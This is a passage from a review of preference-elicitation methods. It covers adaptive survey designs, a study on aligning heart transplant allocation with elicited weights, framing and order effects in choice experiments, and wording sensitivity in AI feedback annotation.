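Zhao and Jun's main experiment comes closest to real conditions because it used Anthropic's dataset, which people had labeled. But those people had judged the pairs before the experiment, as part of building the dataset. The experiment therefore shows which existing labels are most useful for training, but not how annotators would respond if they regularly saw pairs that an algorithm had picked for being unusual or unclear. They might take longer over each pair or become less consistent, and either would reduce the saving.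 A stored dataset also has one fixed answer for each pair, so asking about a pair again provides no new evidence about how much people disagree.

According to the Stanford slides, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs. The closest result among these experiments is the 75% saving that Kveton and colleagues found with simulated answers, which the method could use when it chose the pairs.

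## What is gained when each answer shapes the next question?

An adaptive design replaces the designer's first guesses about the weights with estimates as answers come in. Researchers can adapt between groups, using the first few hundred respondents' answers to improve the questions for the next few hundred. They can also adapt within a single interview, basing each person's questions on her earlier answers. Adapting within an interview can produce a full set of weights for one person, but it is much more sensitive to mistakes.

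### Updating the questions between groups

In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) asked Australian adults to value children's health. The EQ-5D-Y-5L questionnaire describes a child's health on five dimensions: walking around, washing or dressing, usual activities, pain, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each dimension has five levels. One group of adults imagined being in the health states themselves, and another imagined a 10-year-old in them.

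In each task, people first chose between lives A and B, which were equally long but involved different health problems. They then chose between B and a shorter life in full health, which shows how much time they would give up to avoid the problems in B.

The researchers built the first 150 tasks from the weights of an adult questionnaire and a guess that people discount later years at 7.5% a year. After about 200 people had answered, the researchers estimated new weights and used them to build another 150 tasks. They did this three times, so each group of adults worked through 600 tasks in four rounds, and each person answered 15.

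The guess of 7.5% for the discount rate was far too low. The final estimates were 17% for adults imagining themselves and 15% for those imagining a child. At 7.5%, ten years are worth 7.3 times as much as the first year, but at 17% only 5.2 times as much. A fixed design would have used the wrong rate to the end. The new estimates are also uncertain, since Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimated rate ranged from 1% to 117%, depending on factors such as data quality and the choice of tasks.

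Both groups received updated questions, so the study can't show how much the updates helped. The previous section's example suggests how much they could help. A wrong guess there left a survey with 9% of the available information, but correcting the guess after a quarter of the respondents would raise the survey's total to 77%. Most of the benefit comes from the first correction, so a decent pilot may achieve nearly as much as repeated updates.

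Quality checks removed most of the completed surveys:

| People remaining | Imagining themselves | Imagining a 10-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 3,274 | 3,824 |
| Passed a test for bots | 1,268 | 1,782 |
| Took at least 12.5 seconds per task | 1,004 | 1,351 |
| Put traffic lights in reverse order on a scale | Not applied, by mistake | 1,011 |
| Gave consistent answers about age or children | 955 | 947 |

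The bot test estimated from mouse movements whether a respondent was human. The researchers ran it four times and excluded anyone who scored below 50% even once, which probably removed some real people. Because of the mistake with the traffic-light task, 243 people who had failed it stayed in the first group, and their answers helped determine later questions. Leaving them out of the final analysis hardly changed the results. Their influence on the questions is harder to undo, but it should mainly reduce precision, as any bad guess about the weights would.

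Adults judged severe health problems more harshly when they imagined a 10-year-old having them, valuing 42% of health states as worse than being dead for the child, compared with 26% for themselves. Time trade-off studies have tended to find the opposite, because adults are reluctant to give up years of a child's life.

### Narrowing down one person's weights

A survey can adapt to an individual in very simple ways. Thomas, Mulnick and colleagues (2022), in *How do study design features and participant characteristics influence willingness to participate*, described a clinical trial to 487 patients and asked whether they would join. The next five questions improved the trial one feature at a time for patients who said no, and worsened it in the same way for those who said yes. This keeps the questions near the point where each patient might change their mind. Six yes-or-no answers per patient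 cannot determine individual weights for 17 features, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers.

*Uncovering patients' preferences for brand among essential classes of coronary heart disease* (Elmongui, Abu-Sheasha and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with heart patients in Alexandria. After each choice between branded and generic drugs, the interviewer changed the prices until the patient was ready to switch. This method shows how strong the preference was as well as its direction.

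Cutting-plane methods aim for one person's complete set of weights. Suppose a woman is comparing drugs on effectiveness and safety, each scored in points, and her two weights add up to 1. If effectiveness has weight w, safety has weight 1 − w. At first w could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each question offers a trade that would be exactly even if w were in the middle of the remaining range:

| Points of effectiveness or points of safety | Even trade if w is | Her choice | Remaining range |
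|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1 | 0.5 | Effectiveness | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.75 | Safety | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.625 | Effectiveness | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Every answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.001. Ten questions with randomly chosen trades would leave it about 0.17 wide on average.

With convenience as a third attribute, the possible weights form a triangle with one corner for each attribute. Each question corresponds to a line across the triangle, and the answer rules out the weights on one side. Suppose the woman again prefers a point of effectiveness to a point of safety. Half the triangle is left, and the weights at its centre are 0.50 for effectiveness, 0.17 for safety and 0.33 for convenience. At those weights, two points of effectiveness are worth as much as three points of convenience, so a good next question is which of the two she prefers. If she picks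 convenience, 22.5% of the original triangle remains, and the weights at its centre are 0.33 for effectiveness, 0.12 for safety and 0.55 for convenience. With four attributes the lines become planes, which gives the method its name.

### PAPRIKA and other ready-made methods

Hansen and Ombler introduced PAPRIKA ("potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives") in *A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings* (2008). Each question presents two options that differ on only two attributes, and the method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones.

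Taylor, Tuffaha and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research*, used it to weight four criteria for judging research proposals: appropriateness, significance, relevance and feasibility. Each criterion has three levels, which gives 54 possible trade-offs between two criteria. Suppose someone would rather raise appropriateness from low to medium than raise feasibility from low to high. They must then also prefer raising appropriateness from low to high over that same gain in feasibility. They must also prefer either improvement in appropriateness to a smaller gain in feasibility, whether from low to medium or from medium to high, so their one answer settles five more trade-offs.

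Participants answered between 7 and 24 questions each, with a median of 13 to 15, and usually took 5 to 15 minutes. The software then calculated weights for each person. Appropriateness had the highest weight, at about 29%, and feasibility the lowest, at about 19%. To check consistency, the software repeated two questions at the end, and 72% of consumers and 80% of researchers answered both the same way as before. This is a weaker test than predicting answers to new questions. The analysis included 220 of the 332 participants, and most of the rest were excluded because they didn't finish.

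People seem to like PAPRIKA. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025) reports on 123 people who tried five methods on an imaginary treatment decision. They rated how well each method let them express which treatment they preferred. On a five-point scale, PAPRIKA scored 4.0, the standard gamble 3.6, the time trade-off 3.5, dividing up 100 points 3.3, and best-worst scaling 3.1. Most participants were highly educated, and fewer than half of those who started the survey finished it. Their ratings don't show which method measured their preferences most accurately.

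Adaptive conjoint analysis is an older commercial design. People first rate the attributes, then compare pairs of options that they are estimated to value about equally, and the software updates the estimates after each answer. *Conjoint Analysis*, a review of such methods in health care, describes this and a related design, adaptive choice-based conjoint, as increasingly popular. Researchers enter their own attributes and levels into a template, and the software handles the questions and much of the analysis.

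Researchers can also ask people for their weights directly instead of inferring them from choices. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, proposed asking how important each dimension and level of health is. Other researchers turned the method into an online survey called OPUF (online elicitation of personal utility functions). A person rates how bad each level is, weighs the dimensions against one another and places being dead on the same scale. If she attributes 40% of the loss in the worst state to pain, and considers moderate pain half as bad as extreme pain, then the loss from moderate pain is 20% as large as the loss in the worst state.

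*The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* reports a pilot with 50 people in the UK. They took about seven minutes, and their personal weights predicted their choices in a discrete choice experiment with 80% accuracy. Direct questions are especially useful for long questionnaires. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* examines one with nine dimensions of five levels each, which can describe 1,953,125 health states and needs 36 weights. Choice surveys need large samples to estimate that many weights, and respondents have to keep nine dimensions in mind at once. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (2026) proposes using a modified OPUF during consultations, so that doctor and patient can work with the patient's own weights. But the direct approach relies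 on ratings, which have the problems with response scales described earlier.

### What should a heart transplant system achieve?

The most complete recent example of individual adaptation is about donor hearts in the United States. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, point out that researchers usually ask which of two patients should get an organ. In their view this confuses the goals of the system with the means of reaching them. They instead asked people to compare the results that a whole allocation system might produce. Each option listed six outcomes:

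- the average number of life years gained per donor heart
- the one-year survival rate of patients who are waiting and don't get a transplant
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, for example because they have blood type O
- the average distance a heart travels

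In a sample question, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more life years per heart, but it cut the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. People could choose A, B or "too close to call".

Asking about outcomes gives a computer something to optimise, but it leaves out some moral views. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to rank patients by life expectancy cannot express that view by comparing total outcomes.

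The first of the algorithm's two phases is a cutting-plane method with up to 30 questions. For each question, it finds the centre of the weights that are still possible and shows two options that would be equally good at that centre, choosing the trade-off that is most uncertain. This narrows the weights quickly but can stall before reaching the desired precision.

The second phase infers a person's weights by finding her favourite among millions of made-up options. This works because, when all the options are scaled to the same overall length, her favourite is the one whose outcomes are in the same proportions as her weights. The algorithm draws a small random sample of options, asks her to compare them until they are ranked, and removes every other option that the ranking rules out. For example, if she prefers P to Q, then an option that differs from P in the same way as Q, but by more,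 must also be worse than P. Her answers from the first phase rule out further options. The algorithm repeats this process until few options are left.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of outcomes. The proof assumes that people answer without error and that utility is a weighted sum. They justify the weighted sum partly by proving that, without some restriction of this kind, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

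In tests on 20 random sets of weights, asking questions at random failed to reach the target precision within 250 questions. The second phase alone needed over 100 at high precision, and the cutting-plane method needed up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either of these, and fewer than a method that minimises the worst possible regret. A method by Ge and colleagues, which works through the attributes by binary search, needed about as few as the combined algorithm. When simulated people made errors, however, the combined algorithm's estimates were about 30% closer to the true weights than those from Ge's method. At the highest noise level, the combined algorithm's error could still approach 0.35, seven times the target of 0.05.

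### Twenty-six people and a new policy

Zilberstein and colleagues then tried the algorithm on real people, recruited from academic communities. The 26 who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten random questions that the algorithm had not used. The estimated weights matched 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% after excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Agreement rises to 91.2% if wrong predictions count as correct when the model estimated a gap of less than 0.1, so the model rarely made large mistakes.

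The researchers also tested whether language models could do better, since they aren't limited to adding up weights. For each of the thirteen participants who had explained at least one choice in writing, three language models read the person's earlier answers and explanations and predicted the ten held-out answers. Without the person's estimated weights, the models were right 65% to 73% of the time. With them, the best model reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the weights alone, a difference of four answers out of 130. Two of the three models were small: GPT-5.4-mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The result suggests that weighted sums are a reasonable choice here, but the test was far too small to be conclusive.

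On average, life years gained received a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28, while distance received only 0.04. As with any such weights, these depend on the ranges in the survey, which ran from 5 to 22 life years and from 0 to 1,000 miles. Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy to score well on the average weights, using records from January to March 2019, and simulated how it would have done from April to December:

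| | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
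| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Overall score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The optimised policy reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years achieved 92% of this improvement without using the survey. The weights elicited in the survey mattered mainly for disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rate was 5.4 points higher under the optimised policy than under the simple rule.

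The sample is a serious limitation for a policy meant to reflect "human values". Fourteen of the 26 participants had doctorates, and more than half lived in the Northeast. Another 22 people, 46% of everyone who started, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. Some may have been busy, but others probably found the trade-offs too hard or objected to them, so the average weights and accuracy figures describe people willing to answer about 40 such questions. The algorithm estimates each person separately, so it can do little with eight answers, but a hierarchical Bayes model could have used them.

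### When an early answer is wrong

Suppose the woman choosing between effectiveness and safety has a true weight of 0.9 on effectiveness but clicks the wrong button on the first question. The method then rules out every weight above 0.5, and every later question offers a trade that would be even at some weight below 0.5. She correctly picks effectiveness each time, so the estimate ends up at almost exactly 0.5 and none of her answers contradict one another. Random questions would have exposed the mistake, because some would have tested weights above 0.5. Similarly, a single slip in PAPRIKA can settle up to five other questions wrongly.

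A wrong answer caused by hesitation does less damage than one caused by a slip. A person is most likely to hesitate when her true weight is close to the point where the trade is even, so a wrong answer there rules out her true weight but keeps others very close to it. Statistical methods can also reduce the damage by treating weights that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of ruling them out. Zilberstein and colleagues leave a small margin around each cut for the same reason.

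*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to study these problems for moral judgments, such as which patient should get a kidney. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, chosen either at random or by one of two adaptive methods. One method asked about pairs of options that the person was predicted to value about equally. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences.

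When people wavered mainly over close decisions, the Bayesian method beat random questions even with a lot of noise. When their weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it kept its lead only if the variation was small. The researchers also made some people change their weights once, partway through. Before the change, both adaptive methods always beat random questions. With five attributes, the Bayesian method regained the lead within 20 questions even after a complete change of weights. With ten attributes, neither method regained the lead after such a change, and both sometimes did worse than random questions because they had chosen questions to suit the person's old preferences.

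A wrong assumption about how people decide causes similar trouble. Some simulated people used if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 while ignoring their exact age, but the software still fitted a weighted sum. With few attributes, the adaptive methods then did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. An adaptive method chooses questions that distinguish between sets of weights, so it may never choose one that would show that a weighted sum doesn't describe how the person decides. A developer can guard against this by adding some random questions, as Zilberstein and colleagues did at the end of their survey.

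Keswani and colleagues conclude that adaptive questions can still be worthwhile for moral preferences if noise and instability are small and the model is roughly right. Later work on kidney allocation examines whether real people meet these conditions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) looks at how people reason, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at feedback that shifts over time. The heart transplant study gives mild support for weighted-sum models, but its questions were about whole systems, not individual patients.

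Adaptive data can mislead an analyst even when every answer is honest. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a developer asks one annotator to compare them, then asks a second only if B wins. Over many such pairs, A wins every judgment in half of them, one of two judgments in a quarter, and none in the rest. Averaging these shares gives A a 62.5% win rate, while counting all the judgments together gives the correct 50%. Fitting one model to all the answers usually avoids this bias in large samples, as long as the model is right and the choice of questions depended only on recorded answers.

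The data may also be less useful for other purposes. Keswani and colleagues cite research showing that data collected by active learning are tied to the model that selected them and can generalise poorly. This matters for AI developers, who often replace their models and want to reuse the comparisons they have paid for.

### Elicitation by dialogue

In Keswani's simulations, a change of mind partway through is an obstacle. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) instead presents a system designed to help people form their views during the session, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. A person names a value, such as respect, and sees several varied examples of a software agent's behaviour. She says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is basing her judgments on and suggests others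 she might consider. If this changes her mind, she can revise her earlier judgments.

Once she is satisfied, the system shows her the example it is least certain about and asks for her view. The language model then judges new examples with the whole conversation in its prompt, so it serves as a personal reward model.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. Together they used 12 different features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only two people used the same set. After the reflective dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios. The system predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, adjusted for unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful cases, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels also reached 59%. A network trained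 on everyone's labels did no better than chance, which suggests that people meant different things by respect.

In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when harm was unavoidable. The dialogue again beat the version without reflection, by 65% to 53%, but a small network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79%. Receiving each scenario as a list of 26 numbers, much like the attributes in a choice experiment, probably helped the network.

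Blair and colleagues call their method sample-efficient because it needs only four to six examples from each person. In the second study, however, the dialogue took over 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 scenarios took about 12. At that pace, the 30 labels that gave much better predictions would take about seven minutes. The system ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and a current model would probably make better use of the conversation.

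The improvement from dialogue is also hard to interpret. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. They labelled the test scenarios only afterwards, so the system may have predicted their labels better partly because they had adopted its suggestions. A revised view can still be a better one, since people may not have considered some feature until someone mentioned it. To find out how much the system steers people, researchers could randomly vary which features it suggests and see whether people reach different definitions.

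## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Saying that a drug works for 95% of patients is the same as saying that it fails for 5%, so someone with a settled view of the drug should value it equally under either description. Economists call this principle description invariance. A framing effect is a violation of this principle, in which people answer differently because a survey words the same facts differently.

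Suppose a drug helps E percent of patients and fails the other F percent, so E = 100 − F. In a choice model, a weight of w on each point of effectiveness adds w × E to the drug's score, which equals 100w − w × F. The term 100w is the same for every drug, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. If the wording makes no difference, a survey that shows failure rates instead should produce the same weight with a minus sign. Researchers can test this by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

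### Survival or death, protection or pregnancy

Veldwijk, Essers and colleagues (2016), in *Survival or Mortality*, gave Dutch people aged 55 to 65 nine choices about genetic screening for colorectal cancer. One of the four attributes was the risk from the cancer, which one version of the survey described as the chance of surviving it and the other as the chance of dying from it. Of the respondents who saw survival rates, 56% ranked that attribute as the most important, compared with 8% of those who saw mortality rates. People who saw survival rates were also more likely to base their choices on that attribute alone. The wording changed the estimated weights of all four attributes, including the three that both versions described identically.

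In *You've Been Framed*, Quaife and Chiandet (2025) asked 752 women who used contraception to make eight choices between methods. The methods differed in effectiveness, how often a woman had to take them, and whether they contained hormones. The survey software couldn't randomise, so women with even ages read that "95% of women will not become pregnant in 1 year", and women with odd ages read that 5% would.

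Each point of effectiveness had a weight of 0.72 when the survey described effectiveness by the number of pregnancies (negative wording) and 0.59 when it used the number of women who avoided pregnancy (positive wording). Quaife and Chiandet describe this as an 18% increase under negative wording, but the increase from 0.59 to 0.72 is 22%, and 18% is the decrease from 0.72 to 0.59. By these estimates, women would give up 3.2 points of effectiveness for a hormone-free method under the negative wording and 3.9 points under the positive wording.

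The same experiment described effectiveness over one year in some tasks and over three years in others. The three-year figure was the one-year figure cubed, so 95% became 86% and 80% became 51%. Women valued a percentage point of effectiveness 10% less over three years. Quaife and Chiandet note that this is close to the 9.8% reduction produced by three years of discounting at 3.5% a year, the rate used by NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service. The match may be a coincidence. Pregnancies would occur throughout the three years, not all at the end, so discounting at that rate should lower the value by only 3% or 4% relative to the one-year figure. Women may also have felt that a three-year risk applied less to them.

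The abstract gives p-values of 0.04 for the first effect and 0.01 for the second. These numbers match the standard errors in the results table, so the abstract probably mislabels them as p-values. Both estimates are more than three standard errors from zero, which is stronger evidence than the stated p-values suggest.

The two studies found opposite effects of wording. The Dutch respondents gave more importance to survival than to death, while the women gave more weight to pregnancies than to protection. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, can account for both results. Its concept of loss aversion fits the contraceptive study. The theory also holds that people take more risks when facing losses, and Veldwijk and colleagues report that the mortality wording led to risk-seeking behaviour. But because the theory fits both results, researchers can't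 use it to predict which way a new wording will shift people's answers.

The studies also differ in where the effect appeared. When Quaife and Chiandet asked the women directly to rank the attributes, 68% put effectiveness first, with no significant difference between the two wordings, so the rankings alone would not have revealed the effect on choices.

### Effects on the other attributes

Wording may matter less for attributes more ordinary than survival and pregnancy. Smith, Ancillotti and colleagues (2022), in *Does It Matter How You Ask?*, randomly assigned 1,119 Swedish adults to one of three surveys about antibiotics, which described the treatment's outcome as an effectiveness rate, a failure rate or both. The weight on the outcome did not differ significantly between the surveys, but the weights on treatment duration and side effects differed significantly, even though all three surveys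 described those attributes in the same way. Cost and the contribution to antibiotic resistance were the most important attributes in every group.

Smith and colleagues think the wording may have little practical effect, because the models predicted that between 92.4% and 95.2% of people would choose the best antibiotic, depending on the wording. However, when shares are near 100%, differences in utility change them only slightly. On the logistic curve, 92.4% corresponds to a utility gap of 2.5 and 95.2% to a gap of 3.0. The same half-unit shift would turn an even split between two antibiotics into roughly 62% against 38%. The wording could therefore matter more for close decisions, where a survey is most useful.

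Howard and Salkeld (2009), in *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay?*, also found mixed effects of wording. They mailed a survey about bowel cancer tests to 1,920 people in New South Wales, randomly assigning each person one of four wordings, and 1,157 responded. Accuracy in finding cancer influenced people's choices most. Describing a test by the cancers it missed instead of those it found changed the relative importance of the attributes only in some circumstances. However, it significantly changed how much people would pay for a better test and how much harm they would accept for a given benefit. Decision-makers use these two measures, and each is a ratio of two weights, so it combines the errors in both.

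Even the verb in a question can change the answer. When there are two options, rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. Yet in the medication scenario of *Framing the Default*, which had 1,072 participants, 74.9% ended up with the cheaper drug when asked which to choose, but only 58.4% when asked which to reject. The gap appeared whether or not the survey had preselected an option. People probably look for reasons in favour of an option when choosing and reasons against it when rejecting. An annotator asked to pick the better of two chatbot answers may likewise notice different things from one asked to pick the worse.

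### Order, range and perspective

An option's position can affect how often people choose it. In *A simple satisficing model*, British respondents chose among four, seven or ten options arranged in a row. The share choosing an option generally fell from left to right, and more steeply when there were more options. Some people probably stop at the first option that seems good enough. *Beyond Randomization* (Mao, Kessels and Mee, 2025) uses a packaging experiment for Procter & Gamble in Mexico to show that ignoring position effects can severely bias the estimated weights.

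The usual remedy is to randomise the order of the options. This stops the first position from favouring any particular option, but it doesn't remove the effect of position. Suppose the true gap in utility is 1, so 73% of people should choose the better option, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's score. People then choose the better option 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, from which a model that ignores position would estimate a gap of 0.8. Mao and colleagues suggest adding a term for position to the model and designing the survey so that positions are balanced. In their simulations this was about as accurate as randomising, and it is easier to do in a paper survey.

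The order of attributes within an option seems to matter less. *Order of Presentation of Dimensions Does Not Systematically Bias Utility Weights* found no systematic effect of order on the weights for a questionnaire used with cancer patients. *Danish value sets for the EORTC QLU-C10D utility instrument* therefore kept that order fixed and randomised only which life appeared as A and which as B. In a split-sample test, *Does attribute order influence attribute information processing* found that switching the first and last non-monetary attributes didn't affect estimates of how much people valued the options.

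*Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* compared surveys in the UK and Australia that began with either health or wellbeing. Only 4 of 78 weights differed at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. However, the version that began with wellbeing produced more nonsensical weights, in which a worse problem counted as less bad than a milder one. It produced three in the UK and five in Australia, compared with one in each country when health came first.

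Researchers also influence answers through the range of levels they show. Quaife and Chiandet left out contraceptives that are over 99% effective, partly because they feared levels close to 100% would dominate every choice. The range may also affect how much the wording matters. Protecting 99% of women sounds much like protecting 95%, but a 5% risk of pregnancy sounds five times as bad as a 1% risk. When protection drops from 90% to 80%, the risk only doubles. An experiment that varied both the wording and the range could test this, but these framing studies each used a single range.

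Answers also depend on whose life the respondent considers. In the Australian study described earlier, adults rated severe health problems as worse for a child than for themselves. Other surveys ask people to answer as a planner would. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people would have to benefit from one treatment to match a given number benefiting from another. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a study comparing health gains for children and adults, cites research by Ubel and colleagues that found the order of such questions strongly affected the answers. People anchored later answers on the group sizes in earlier questions, and some questions prompted them to think about fairness and discrimination.

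The question "Which response is better?" also doesn't specify which perspective to take. An annotator can judge which answer she would like to receive, which would suit a typical user, or which an AI system ought to give.

### What the remedies can do

Showing respondents both wordings may not remove the effect of framing. Smith and colleagues tested this in an earlier conference analysis, *The IMPACT of Framing an Attribute As Failure or Effectiveness on Preferences* (2020), and found that people who saw both the failure and effectiveness rates answered much like those who saw only effectiveness. The researchers infer that respondents focus on the positive information. If so, a survey that shows both wordings may appear neutral but get nearly the same answers as one that shows only the positive wording.

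Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings lets researchers estimate how much wording matters, but it doesn't produce a neutral answer. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend using several wordings in the main survey as well as the pilot for this reason. In the contraceptive study, the model that ignored wording gave effectiveness a weight of 0.65. This was the average of the weights under the two wordings, 0.59 and 0.72, adjusted for how many women saw each, so a different split of the sample would have given a different result. It is therefore more honest to report the range than the average. If a decision is the same at both ends of the range, the choice between these wordings doesn't affect it.

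Absolute numbers show the size of a change in risk. "Halves the risk" could mean a fall from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10 or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. But the contraceptive survey used absolute percentages, and the wording still changed the results. Counts of people can also be framed positively or negatively. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* describes a trial that compared "effective for 4 out of 10 people" with "ineffective for 6 out of 10". Stating the time period is another simple improvement, but Quaife and Chiandet cite a review in which only half of choice experiments did so.

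Pilots are useful for finding wording that people misread. In the contraceptive pilot, 11 people thought aloud as they answered, and some took "three-monthly" to mean three times a month, so the researchers changed it to "one every 3 months". Eleven people are far too few to detect an 18% difference between two wordings that everyone understands, so a pilot this small can't replace a randomised comparison.

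According to Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner (2024) in *Ordering Effects versus Cognitive Burden*, randomising the order of attributes cancels any ordering bias on average. They also consider the effort for respondents, who have to find each attribute again whenever the order changes. A reasonable compromise is to randomise the order once for each person and then keep it.

### Wording in AI feedback

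Most preference datasets used to train AI record one question in one wording, so they can't show how people would have answered another wording. The closest evidence comes from people rating texts that are worded differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harm of AI prompts from 0 to 100. They compared each annotator's ratings within three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

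The 16.7% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the annotators did not rate the same prompt twice and some of the difference may be carelessness that would have occurred anyway. The figure also comes from only three pairs, and the wording varied in the material being judged, not in the question. In a small additional survey that changed the wording minimally, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not design it as a controlled experiment.

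*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews experiments in which annotators labelled posts for hate speech and offensive language. The results changed significantly when researchers split the task over two screens, and the order of the two labels also affected them. The paper also cites survey research showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. If this applies to annotation, the judgments that developers can't check by computer are the most exposed to framing.

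The texts an annotator has just read can also affect how she scores the next one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator felt she scored texts as less subjective than she otherwise would have when they came after several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper also lists similar sequence effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

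Replacing people with language models doesn't eliminate the effect of the order in which options appear. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested three OpenAI language models by having them compare two business models, then swapping the order. All three gave somewhat different answers after the swap, with GPT-4o-mini changing the least. These language models are old and the test used only 20 runs per condition, but swapping the order is easy enough that any developer can repeat the test with a current model.

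### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Every reward-learning method assumes some rule by which people turn their values into choices. Researchers usually try to make the rule fit people better, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately used wording to try to bring annotators' choices closer to the rule.

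Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. Under the partial return rule, people prefer the path that collected more points, while under the regret rule they prefer the path with fewer departures from the best possible play. The two rules can favor different paths, for example when one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and the other drives straight toward the goal.

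The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and had them practise choosing by it, and a follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a different game. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", while in the other versions people were asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making".

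A last experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. This made regret distinguishable from a third rule, expected return, which also counts where the vehicle happened to end up. The question for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention, control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Rewards learned from the answers |
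|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Train | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Train | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train, then test in a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train, then test in a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| Reword | Partial return | 9, 9 | Slightly | Better |
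| Reword | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword, game with chance | Expected return | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last column shows how often a vehicle trained on the learned rewards played nearly perfectly, compared with one trained on the control group's answers. Displaying the quantities had a clear effect, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which are what a developer is trying to learn. Training people is practical and also worked, except that those who had learned to calculate regret did not apply it in the new game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

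Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but it has the weakest evidence. The question about where to start unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret, but not towards expected return. The statistical tests also compare individual answers, and nine people giving about 50 answers each provide much less independent evidence than 450 people giving one each. In one case, the learned rewards improved even though the answers had not moved towards the rule, so some of the improvements in the last column may be due to chance.

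### Better measurement or manufactured agreement?

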